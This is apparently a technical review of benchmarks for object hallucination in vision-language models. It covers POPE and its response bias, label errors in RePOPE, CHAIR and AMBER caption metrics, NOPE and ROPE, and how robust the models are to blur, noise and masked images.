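LLaVA's accuracy is 16 points below MiniGPT-4's, but their sensitivities are close. With a neutral criterion, the theory predicts accuracies of about 66% for LLaVA and 68% for MiniGPT-4. Most of the difference may therefore come from LLaVA's bias toward answering "yes" rather than from a weaker ability to detect objects. This is only suggestive, because LLaVA's estimate depends on 27 "no" answers, two of which were wrong. A few more errors among them would lower its $d'$ considerably.

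*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that a model may hallucinate because it lacks knowledge, which is a failure of sensitivity, or because its criterion is too liberal, so it answers "yes" too readily. A method for reducing hallucination that only makes the criterion stricter will lower the false positive rate, but the model will miss more objects. A method that raises sensitivity can reduce both errors.

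Strong recent models can still have a large response bias. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports criteria ranging from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled 87% of the portraits "AI", to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which labelled almost all of them real. People from their twenties to their sixties had criteria near zero. Judging whether a portrait is real is a different task from judging whether an object is in an image, so these figures don't show how the same models would do on POPE.

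The criterion $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, so a lower value doesn't always mean that the model has become more biased towards "yes". InstructBLIP's $c$ falls from −0.3 in the random setting to −0.7 in the adversarial one, but its recall is almost the same in both, so its threshold has probably not moved. The absent objects are more plausible in the adversarial setting, which shifts their distribution, and the midpoint with it, towards that of the present objects.

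Weaker evidence can have a similar effect. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule and answers "yes" whenever the posterior odds of presence exceed 1. With two equally wide bell curves, its criterion is then

$$c = -\frac{\ln(\text{prior odds})}{d'}$$

For a fork with prior odds of 4 to 1, this gives a criterion of −0.7 if $d'$ is 2 and −1.4 if $d'$ is 1. As $d'$ falls from 2 to 1, the false positive rate rises from 38% to 81%, although the prior odds are unchanged. A more negative criterion on poor images therefore does not by itself show that a model's prior odds have changed.

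### Why higher accuracy need not mean fewer hallucinations

A model can be more accurate than another and still hallucinate more, because accuracy also counts missed objects. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 openly available models on POPE and published each model's counts of correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" answers. In the adversarial setting, Ovis2-8B was 88.6% accurate and PaliGemma2-3B 87.7%, but Ovis2-8B hallucinated 132 of the 1,500 absent objects and PaliGemma2-3B only 64. Ovis2-8B was more accurate because it missed 210 present objects, while PaliGemma2-3B missed 305.

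F1 can be even more misleading. Averaged over the three settings, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest F1 of the 17 models, 90.1%, and PaliGemma2-3B came fourteenth with 87.4%. But InternVL2.5-26B's false positive rate was 14.4%, more than five times PaliGemma2-3B's 2.7%. PaliGemma2-3B would therefore be the better choice for avoiding hallucination. Whether it is better overall depends on how much missed objects matter, since it missed about a fifth of the objects present and InternVL2.5-26B missed 7%.

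### Sensitivity to wording and to how answers are read

Li and colleagues designed POPE partly because CHAIR, an older measure that counts absent objects in free descriptions, gave very different results when they changed the request. They tested LLaVA with four versions of the POPE question, such as "Does the image contain" and "Can you see", and with four requests for a short description, which they scored with CHAIR. The POPE F1 score averaged 67.43, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The CHAIR score averaged 13.88, with a standard deviation of 3.22, and ranged from 10.5 to 18.8.

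The comparison of four question wordings may make POPE look more stable than it is. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every setting, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 regardless of wording. LLaVA scored exactly that with one of the four wordings. A better test of stability would use a model that gives both answers often enough for the wording to affect its score.

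The way a tester converts the model's output into "yes" or "no" can also change the score. A language model's vocabulary contains separate tokens for "yes", "Yes" and the same words with a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 questions and found that its answers always began with the capitalised form with a space in front. They then compared two ways to read the answers. The first method took the answer the model produced. The second compared the model's scores for the lower-case tokens without a space, which the model never produced.

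Under the faulty method, 924 of the 1,644 "no" answers in the adversarial setting became "yes". The number of false positives went from 182 to 842, the yes rate from 45% to 76%, and F1 from 82.21 down to 76.08. The model's answers were identical in both cases. (The correctly read answers give a $d'$ of about 1.9 and a $c$ of 0.2, so this model leans slightly towards "no", unlike the original LLaVA.)

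The 6.13-point difference is larger than the adversarial improvement that five of six papers surveyed by Jayakumar and Thilak report for their methods. Those papers give starting scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B that range from 73.54 to 82.07, and none explains how the answers were read. The range does not show that any of them used the faulty method, because the prompt, the decoding method or the numerical precision could also account for it. Jayakumar and Thilak, for their part, ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form. Comparing POPE scores from different papers is therefore risky, and a gain of one or two points is convincing only if the same code produced both scores.

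### Errors in the labels

POPE's answers are only as good as the MS-COCO labels behind them. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 photographs again and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. The labels for "yes" turned out to be much worse than those for "no":

| Original answer | Questions | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | all settings | 9.3% | 13.8% |
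| No | all settings | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| No | random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley labelled as broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels tend to involve objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Typical ambiguous cases are whether a teddy bear counts as a bear and whether an airport vehicle counts as a car. The higher rates in the popular and adversarial settings make sense, because an object that is common or typical of a scene is more likely to be present but unnoticed.

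RePOPE, the corrected version, reverses the wrong answers and removes the ambiguous questions, which changes the rankings a great deal. InternVL2.5-26B falls from first to tenth by average F1, and InternVL2.5-78B rises from twelfth to second. InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss an average of 254 objects per setting with the original labels, but it misses 78 with the corrected ones. In many of the other cases, it was presumably right to say that there was no motorcycle or laptop, but was marked wrong because of the faulty labels.

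RePOPE's corrections almost double the number of false positives for most models in the random setting, because they turn some "yes" questions into "no" questions about lookalikes, which models often get wrong. In the adversarial setting, the number falls slightly. Averaged over the three settings, false positive rates barely change. InternVL2.5-26B goes from 14.4% to 13.9%, and PaliGemma2-3B from 2.7% to 2.9%. The original POPE's false positive rates are therefore more dependable than its F1 scores, at least when averaged over the settings. Removing and reversing questions also leaves RePOPE with more questions whose correct answer is "no" than "yes". As a result, a model that always says "yes" no longer has an accuracy of 50%, and the formula for recovering the false positive rate no longer applies.

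### Where recent models stand

By 2025, most openly available models scored well above the 2023 results. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested had average accuracies between 87.1% and 90.5% with the original labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) found accuracies between 79.5% and 88.5% for nine models, with seven above 85%, and concluded that POPE leaves little room to distinguish between them. The paper's figures are rough because it used only 200 questions per setting. Even with 3,000 questions, an accuracy near 88% has a margin of error of about one point in either direction.

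*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) lists accuracy and F1 for several models in the adversarial setting. On a balanced test, the other metrics can be calculated from these two, because recall equals F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1). The last two columns below give approximate values calculated this way.

| Model (adversarial setting) | Accuracy | F1 | Missed objects | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
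| LLaVA-v1.5 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.9 | 83.5 | 13% | 21% |
| InternVL3 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 20% | 7% |
| Gemma3n | 86.8 | 85.6 | 21% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8 | 88.1 | 9% | 15% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is almost nine points more accurate than LLaVA-v1.5, entirely because it finds more of the objects that are present. The two models hallucinate absent objects about equally often. Gemma3n is one point less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but hallucinates about a third as often. In both comparisons, accuracy is a misleading measure of progress on hallucination.

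Results for the same model also differ between papers. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* gives Qwen3-VL-8B an average accuracy of 84.51% over the three settings. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, quote 88.84% for the same model from another paper, along with 89.11% for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. The four-point gap between the two Qwen3-VL-8B scores is larger than the spread across all 17 models in the *RePOPE* comparison. The table includes only openly available models, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial systems of 2026 perform.

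A model that scores near 90% may still hallucinate objects often, because the questions cover only MS-COCO's 80 object types. The popular setting is narrower still, because it asks about the three most common types missing from each photograph, and these will often be the same few. RePOPE also shows that some of the remaining error comes from wrong labels.

Wang, Cui and colleagues show how much the choice of absent object matters. For each of 258 MS-COCO photographs, they had a model propose an absent object that looks like something in the picture, such as a magazine when there is a newspaper. People checked 114 of these objects and confirmed that 113 were absent. The researchers then put yes/no questions to ten recent models, five of which they also ran with step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models correctly recognised the real object 97.4% of the time but correctly rejected the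 lookalike only 77.8% of the time, a false positive rate of about 22%. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has a reported score of 89.11% on POPE, accepted 26% of the lookalikes.

These questions are difficult because the image contains something that looks like the absent object, such as a newspaper when the question asks about a magazine. POPE's adversarial questions instead ask about objects that are likely to be in the scene, such as a fork on a laid table, even if nothing there looks like one. A model could improve on one kind of question and not on the other.

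### NOPE and ROPE

*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces yes/no questions with open ones whose correct answer is "none", "nobody" or something similar. For example, a question about a photograph of an empty room might be "Who is sitting on the chair?" The benchmark has 29,500 of these questions, all generated using language models. An answer counts as a hallucination if it names an object when there is none, and as merely incorrect if it is a wrong answer to any other kind of question, whereas yes/no accuracy combines the two errors.

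All ten models that Lovenia and colleagues tested on NOPE answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. These scores are far worse than any on POPE, partly because always saying "yes" or "no" earns 50% there, while open questions guarantee no such minimum. NOPE's questions are also worded as if there were something to name. Because a model could get a perfect score on NOPE by always replying "none", Lovenia and colleagues also tested the models on nine sets of ordinary questions about images.

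ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests several objects at once. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) drew red boxes around five objects in an image and asked models to name each one from a list of 50. Models made more mistakes when the five objects were of different types. On images outside the training splits of the source datasets, GPT-4o named 80% of the objects correctly when all five were of the same type and 54% when all five were different. LLaVA-13B scored 63% and 8%. When asked about the differing objects one at a time, LLaVA-13B got 23% right, so naming several together made the task harder for it. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same either way.

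Some of the good results on identical objects came from models repeating an earlier name. The researchers showed LLaVA four objects of one type followed by one of another type, and supplied the correct names for the first four. Its accuracy on the fifth fell almost to zero, from 23% when they asked about that object alone, and nearly all of its wrong answers repeated the earlier name. The text in the context overrode the image, which a test with one object per question cannot detect.

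Chen and colleagues call all of these errors hallucinations, although every box in ROPE contains an object, so the model is misnaming something real. If a model calls the fifth object an apple because the other four are apples, "yes" would still be the correct answer to a POPE question about whether the image contains apples.

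## Do yes/no scores agree with free descriptions and with question answering?

People more often ask a model to describe a photograph or help with a practical question than to say whether the photograph contains a fork. A good POPE score is therefore most useful if it predicts how a model does on these other tasks, and the available comparisons suggest that it does so only partly. Models seldom mention an object if they answer "no" when asked whether it is present, but a model can improve on yes/no questions without inventing fewer objects in its descriptions.

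### Scoring a free description with CHAIR

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with those known to be in the image. It has two versions, one for individual objects and one for whole captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

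Suppose a model describes three photographs. In the first, which shows a laid table, it names a dining table, a bowl, a spoon, a bottle and a fork, but there is no bottle or fork. In the second, it correctly names a dog and a frisbee. In the third, it names a woman, a phone and a bench, but there is no bench. Three of the ten objects named are absent, so CHAIR$_I$ is 30%. Two of the three captions name an absent object, so CHAIR$_S$ is 67%.

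*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets CHAIR$_I$ as the probability that an object named by the model is a hallucination. Neither version of CHAIR counts the objects that the model leaves out. If the model had named only the bowl, the dog and the woman, both scores would have been a perfect 0%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions.

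CHAIR recognises only objects on a fixed list, which for MS-COCO means the 80 labelled types and their synonyms. Li and colleagues also criticise it for relying on hand-written matching rules, which nobody had adapted to the way multimodal language models write. For example, a rule that only looks for object names could count the bottle in "there is no bottle on the table" as a hallucination.

### The effect of prompt and length

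Researchers now apply CHAIR to whole paragraphs as well as to one-sentence captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks models to describe the image in detail and allows them up to 512 tokens. One invented object is enough for the whole paragraph to count as hallucinated under CHAIR$_S$.

Small changes to the request can have a large effect. Li and colleagues asked five models either to "generate a short caption of the image" or to "provide a brief description of the given image". The table gives the results, with the short caption first. Length is the average length of the text.

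| Model | CHAIR$_I$ (%) | CHAIR$_S$ (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 → 30.2 | 25.4 → 76.8 | 35.8 → 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 → 18.8 | 32.7 → 62.7 | 64.3 → 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 → 18.2 | 15.0 → 36.2 | 11.6 → 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 9.5 → 31.5 | 24.7 → 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 8.5 → 7.5 |

LLaVA's sentence-level hallucination rate nearly doubled between the two requests, from 32.7% to 62.7%, although both ask for something short. The ranking of the models also changed, with LLaVA's CHAIR$_I$ lower than MultiModal-GPT's for one request and higher for the other. InstructBLIP wrote very short captions for both, and its scores hardly changed.

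CHAIR$_S$ would rise with length even if the model were equally reliable about every object. If each named object has a probability $p$ of being absent, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among $n$ objects is

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_S \approx 1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 10%, the chance that a caption contains an error is 27% if it names three objects and 65% if it names ten.

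By the same formula, LLaVA's scores correspond to about 3.6 objects per caption with the first request and 4.7 with the second. If CHAIR$_I$ had stayed at 10.5%, the extra objects would have raised CHAIR$_S$ from 33% to only about 41%. Most of the increase in CHAIR$_S$ therefore seems to come from each mentioned object being more likely to be hallucinated, which fits the finding that hallucinations tend to occur late in a description. The estimate is approximate because hallucinations are not independent. One invented object can lead to another.

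A method that makes descriptions shorter can lower both CHAIR scores without improving the model's use of the image. A fair comparison needs the same request and token limit, and should report the length or recall of the descriptions.

### How THRONE and AMBER score longer text

*THRONE* uses language models to find hallucinated objects in free responses. In principle, a language model can recognise a synonym or a negation that a matching rule would miss, although it can misread the text. The benchmark uses publicly available language models because a company can change a commercial one at any time, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

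Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, avoid using a language model as a judge. Their benchmark includes yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations, as well as a test of free descriptions. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) uses the description test, with 1,004 samples, and reports its four scores:

- CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image's annotations.
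- Cover is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions.
- Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object.
- Cog measures how often the model names objects from a prepared list of things that people might also wrongly expect to see.

If the annotations for the laid table list a dining table, a bowl, a spoon and a cup, the description in the earlier example mentions three of the four. Its Cover score is 75%, and its CHAIR score is 40% because two of the five objects it mentions are absent.

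Reporting Cover makes it harder for a model to do well by saying little. In *Attention Reallocation*, a method that redistributes a model's attention gave the best CHAIR, Hal and Cog scores in most settings tested. On most models, its Cover score was similar to or better than the alternatives' scores, so shorter or emptier descriptions probably don't explain the improvement.

Different scores can also favor different models. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models on AMBER. Molmo-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B had almost the same CHAIR score, 8.4% and 8.1%, but 47.0% of Molmo's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 26.9% of Qwen's. Molmo also covered more of the annotated objects, 65.4% against 37.6%. The two models were about equally reliable per object, but Molmo named more objects and so had more chances to make a mistake.

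### Consistent answers without better descriptions

Li and colleagues checked whether models' answers on POPE agree with the captions they write. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 objects, 5 of which appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "yes" about all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" about 961 of the 1,034 it had mentioned.

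These counts are evidence that the two tasks draw on some of the same information, but the result for denied objects is weaker evidence than it appears. InstructBLIP rarely hallucinates in captions, so there were few opportunities for a contradiction. At its usual CHAIR$_I$ of about 2.6%, only around 17 of its 664 mentions would have been hallucinations. The MiniGPT-4 counts are also hard to reconcile, since 73 of the objects the model mentioned did not receive a "yes", but only five of the objects it denied were in its captions. Some of its answers may have contained neither "yes" nor "no", which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

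More importantly, the check doesn't show that a model mentions the objects it wrongly accepts. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for about 45% of the absent objects in the adversarial setting, but only 3.7% of its short captions contained any hallucinated object. So most of the errors that POPE finds in this model would not appear in its short captions.

*THRONE* evaluates many models and concludes that improvements on existing measures do not reduce hallucination in free responses. It calls hallucinations in free responses Type I and those in answers to specific questions Type II. Conversely, training on its data, discussed earlier, improved descriptions but not POPE scores.

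A model can pass the consistency check even when its yes/no score improves and its descriptions don't. Suppose a model wrongly says that 450 of 1,500 absent objects are present, and mentions 20 of those in its descriptions. Further training teaches it to reject 300 of the other 430. Its false positive rate falls from 30% to 10%, but its descriptions contain the same 20 errors. It passes the consistency check both before and after training because its descriptions never mention an object that it denies is present.

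One possible explanation, from signal detection theory, is that a model may need more evidence to mention an object unprompted than to agree that it is there when asked. Training could then change the threshold for saying "yes" without affecting which objects the model mentions. Training could also fail to improve descriptions because POPE asks about only a few absent objects per photograph, while a description can include any absent object.

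### Blank and half-hidden images

Lan and colleagues provide a sharper comparison by testing the same models on both tasks with either the top half of each picture or the whole picture blacked out. All figures in the table are percentages, and the POPE figures come from a version in which models could also answer "unknown".

| Model | POPE false positive rate: full image / half black / all black | AMBER CHAIR: full image / half black / all black |
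|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 / 1 / 0 | 7.4 / 8.9 / 48.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 / 16 / 36 | 5.5 / 8.7 / 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 / 0 / 0 | 7.2 / 11.7 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 / 1 / 0 | 6.8 / 11.5 / 76.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3 / 1 / 0 | 8.1 / 10.8 / 71.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2 / 1 / 0 | 5.1 / 6.3 / 0.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 5 / 3 / 0 | 8.4 / 10.6 / 0.0 |

With half of the image hidden, the false positive rate on POPE fell in five models and rose only in Gemma, while CHAIR rose in all seven. The POPE changes are small and depend on about 150 questions about absent objects, so the individual differences are uncertain. Still, someone using only POPE would conclude that hiding half the image hardly increases hallucination, while the descriptions suggest that it does.

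The difference is much larger for the black images. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to every POPE question, so it never hallucinated there, but 95.5% of its descriptions named at least one hallucinated object. This is probably because "no" is a safe answer to a question about a particular object, whereas a request for a description suggests that there is something to describe.

Not all models behaved this way. InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B scored zero on every AMBER measure, presumably because they named no objects that the benchmark recognises. Qwen3-VL-32B hallucinated in only 5.1% of its descriptions, so its high CHAIR score must come from a small number of objects. Lan and colleagues warn that such extreme results may reflect how particular models respond or how the benchmark processes their answers. AMBER also compares the descriptions with the annotations of the original image, so a lucky guess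 about a hidden object counts as correct.

### Three kinds of question in robustness studies

Studies of robustness often include POPE alongside broader tests of question answering. Oh and colleagues use open-ended questions, closed-form questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and POPE.

For open-ended questions there is no single correct answer, so they use GPT-4o as a judge. It gives one mark to the model's answer and another to a reference answer. The score is the average ratio of the two:

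$$\text{relative score} = 100 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i, f(x_i))}{r(x_i, y_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is an image with a question, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, $y_i$ is the reference answer and $r$ is the judge's mark. If the judge gives the model's answer 6 and the reference answer 8, the relative score for that question is 75. The researchers average three runs of the judge.

A LLaVA-Bench score is the model's mark as a percentage of the reference answer's mark, averaged across questions. It is therefore not the percentage of questions answered correctly, and it can exceed 100. The ordinary LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 77.8 on LLaVA-Bench-COCO but 156.9 on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder. A few weak references can raise the score substantially. If a model receives 4 against a reference's 8 on one question and 6 against 2 on another, its score is 175, although the model and the references both total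 10.

The judge can give credit to a useful answer that uses different words from the reference. But it gives one mark for everything it assesses, so a low mark might reflect an invented object, a missed object, poor reasoning or an awkward explanation. An answer with one small hallucination may still get a high mark. GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers for two of the test sets, which could favour answers written in its own style.

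Closed-form questions don't need a judge because researchers can check whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. Oh and colleagues use four such tests: ScienceQA (science), MMMU (many academic disciplines), MME (yes/no questions), and MMStar (multiple-choice questions). These tests can show whether a method damages a model's general knowledge or reasoning. However, a wrong multiple-choice answer doesn't show how the model interpreted the image. Oh and colleagues also use only the original versions of the tests, so their results don't measure how much performance drops when images are blurred or noisy.

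They also scored POPE by exact match. Of the three tasks, only POPE focuses on whether objects are present, but its accuracy still counts both hallucinations and missed objects as errors. They damaged copies of the POPE photographs but left the questions unchanged, because a typo in an object's name could change the question's meaning.

Some results for the ordinary LLaVA-v1.5-7B show how different the scales are:

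| Test | Type of score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench-COCO | judge's mark relative to a reference | 77.8 |
| POPE | exact match | 87.0 |
| ScienceQA | exact match | 64.6 |
| MMMU | exact match | 35.6 |
| MME | exact match | 69.7 |
| MMStar | exact match | 33.7 |

Even the exact-match scores are not directly comparable, because the chance of guessing correctly differs between benchmarks. Guessing gives 50% on POPE, so a score of 87% is 74% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On MMStar, where each question has four options, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 33.7% is 12% of the way.

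A gain in points also means different things on different tests. A gain of three points on POPE means that the model gets 270 more of the 9,000 questions right. On LLaVA-Bench-COCO, which has 90 questions, it means that the average ratio of the judge's marks rose by 0.03, which might come from small improvements in many answers or large ones in a few. A larger gain on POPE therefore doesn't show that a method helps more with hallucination than with open-ended questions. Researchers can instead compare two methods on the same test and check whether one is better on all three tasks. In the study by Oh and colleagues, two alternative training methods improved POPE results under image changes but did poorly on open-ended questions.

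### Do models that do well on POPE answer questions better?

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared three models on POPE and on ordinary questions about the same image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. The A-OKVQA questions require knowledge of the world, and the GQA questions are about the contents of a scene. The POPE figures are F1 scores in the random setting, with labels from the automatic tool SEEM.

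| Model | POPE, A-OKVQA images | A-OKVQA questions | POPE, GQA images | GQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 87.20 | 59.68 | 85.32 | 62.12 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.47 | 38.69 | 67.13 | 42.24 |
| LLaVA | 66.64 | 50.51 | 66.56 | 47.60 |

InstructBLIP scored highest on every test, but it had trained on A-OKVQA. MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA by almost six points on POPE with A-OKVQA images, but LLaVA was almost 12 points ahead on the A-OKVQA questions. Li and colleagues suggest this is because MiniGPT-4's instruction data came only from image captions, whereas LLaVA's included complex questions.

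The difference may also come from LLaVA's bias towards "yes". Its F1 on both collections is about what it would get by always answering "yes", but this bias hurts its score much less on questions such as what a tool in the picture is for. On the GQA images, MiniGPT-4 led on POPE by less than one point, so only the A-OKVQA result shows a clear reversal.

More recent models no longer answer "yes" to almost everything. Lan and colleagues give accuracies on POPE, A-OKVQA and MME for the same seven models that they tested on AMBER:

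| Model | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME | AMBER CHAIR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 88 | 89 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 | 89 | 88 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 92 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 86 | 81 | 7.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 95 | 82 | 79 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 84 | 83 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 77 | 80 | 7.4 |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Calculated from this table, the correlation is 0.76 between POPE and A-OKVQA and 0.65 between POPE and MME. It is only 0.29 between POPE and AMBER's CHAIR, counting a lower CHAIR score as better. The highest correlation is 0.89, between A-OKVQA and MME.

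In this small group, models that do well on POPE also tend to do well on closed-form questions, but POPE scores predict little about hallucination in descriptions. Qwen3-VL-32B has the highest scores on A-OKVQA and MME but the second-highest CHAIR. Gemma-3-12B is tied for last on POPE but has the second-lowest CHAIR.

These correlations are tentative. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one between A-OKVQA and MME does. Lan and colleagues also used only 300 POPE questions, so an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points in either direction, which is enough to change most of the POPE ranking. POPE may also agree with the closed-form tests because newer models are better at many things, in which case the agreement is weak evidence that reducing hallucination improves question answering.

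### How much of the image do the tests require?

If a model can answer a benchmark's questions without the image, a high score is poor evidence that the model sees well. Lan and colleagues found that POPE requires the image. When they replaced each image with a black picture, six of the seven models were 50% or 51% accurate, and Gemma-3-12B was 57% accurate. On MME, which also uses yes/no questions, accuracy fell to between 50% and 56%.

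A-OKVQA depends less on the image. Models given a black picture still scored between 38% and 51%. Lan and colleagues describe this as near chance, but the standard multiple-choice version has four options, so guessing would score only 25%. If Lan and colleagues used that version, the models could answer many questions from general knowledge or from clues in the options.

POPE requires an image, but not much detail. In one experiment, randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. This result overstates how much of the image the models can do without, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from different patches, so the remaining tokens may describe parts of the image whose own tokens were deleted.

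Blackening the image itself avoids this problem and has a larger effect. With the top half black, POPE accuracy fell from 94–98% to 85–89%. With three quarters black, it was still 76–81%. The models lost accuracy mostly by missing objects, many of which were presumably hidden. A "no" about a hidden object still counts as wrong, because POPE's correct answers come from the original photograph.

The researchers also took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", found the object with automatic tools, and blacked out only its pixels. The models still said the object was there in 67% to 94% of cases, compared with 93% to 99% for the original images. When the researchers blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, the range was 44% to 84%. Lan and colleagues conclude that the surrounding scene may be enough to support a "yes". The rectangle results are more convincing, because a black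 shape with the outline of a dog is still good evidence of a dog.

A third change is closer to a test of object hallucination. The researchers used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated, and checked the results by hand. The correct answer was then "no", but the six models they tested still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of the 117 cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B did worst. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" for 34% of the replaced objects, but for only about 1% of the absent objects in the ordinary POPE questions. As with the erased objects in *ReactBench*, the scene still suggests the missing object. A model with an excellent POPE score can therefore hallucinate often when the absent object would fit the scene particularly well.

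How strongly a model favours an answer can also change without affecting accuracy. For questions about present objects, the average probability of "yes" was 93% with the original image, 77% with the object's pixels blackened and 61% with the rectangle blackened. If the probability fell from 93% to 77% on a single question, the answer would still count as correct, but the model would be closer to switching to "no" if the image lost more detail.

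## Do blur, noise and other image changes make models hallucinate more?

Blur, noise and similar changes lower a model's score on POPE by a few points, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. A model that can no longer make out an object may answer "no" more often, so it misses more objects but hallucinates fewer. Two recent Qwen models seem to behave this way on yes/no questions, though not under every kind of image change. In free descriptions, the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image tends to rise slightly as image quality drops.

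### How much accuracy falls

Oh and colleagues made nine corrupted copies of each POPE photograph and left the questions unchanged. Two are blurred, one as if the lens were out of focus and one as if it had zoomed during the exposure. Three contain random noise (Gaussian, shot or speckle). The other four have altered contrast, altered brightness, fog or frost. The table gives accuracy for three ordinarily trained models, averaged over the nine corruptions.

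| Model | Original images | Corrupted images | Loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 86.98 | 84.12 | 2.86 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 87.14 | 84.02 | 3.12 |
| Prism-7B | 87.54 | 85.29 | 2.25 |

These losses are small compared with the 14 points InstructBLIP lost on POPE when Li and colleagues asked about plausible absent objects instead of randomly chosen ones, using the same photographs. Prism-7B, which combines two vision encoders, has the smallest loss of the three models, but its training also differs from LLaVA's, so the encoders may not be the reason.

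For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a loss of 2.86 points means about 257 more wrong answers out of 9,000. Oh and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether these are new hallucinations, newly missed objects or a mix. Accuracy would also fall by the same amount if the model missed 500 more objects and hallucinated 243 fewer, in which case corruption would have reduced hallucination.

### Two Qwen models that said "no" more often

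Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, looked at the two kinds of error separately. They tested the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on POPE's 3,000 adversarial questions and changed the photographs in several ways:

- shifting the picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the other
- adding or cutting off a border of up to 16 pixels
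- shrinking the picture to 90% and restoring its size, or shrinking it and padding the edges
- rotating it by 30 degrees in either direction
- printing text on it

They didn't have the models write an answer. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers:

$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{image, question}) - \log P(\text{No} \mid \text{image, question})$$

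The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative. Because the margin is continuous, it can show that a model is close to changing its answer.

The researchers also asked the questions with a blank image to find out how the models would answer without evidence. Nearly all the answers were "no". This agrees with the black-image test by Lan and colleagues, in which Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for every object.

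When a model had wrongly said that an absent object was in the original photograph, changing the image tended to push the margin towards "no". Wani and colleagues report an average "flip margin" of about −0.96. If this is the margin after the answer has changed, "no" had become about 2.6 times as probable as "yes". They conclude that image changes reduce both false positives and recall.

Wani and colleagues attribute these false "yes" answers to fragile visual features. If the edge of a napkin looks a little like a fork, for example, rotating or rescaling the photograph disturbs the resemblance, and the model goes back to "no". The same changes can disturb the features of a real fork that is small or half hidden, which is why the model also misses more objects. They argue that the language model's bias can't cause the false "yes" answers, because it is towards "no" when the image is blank.

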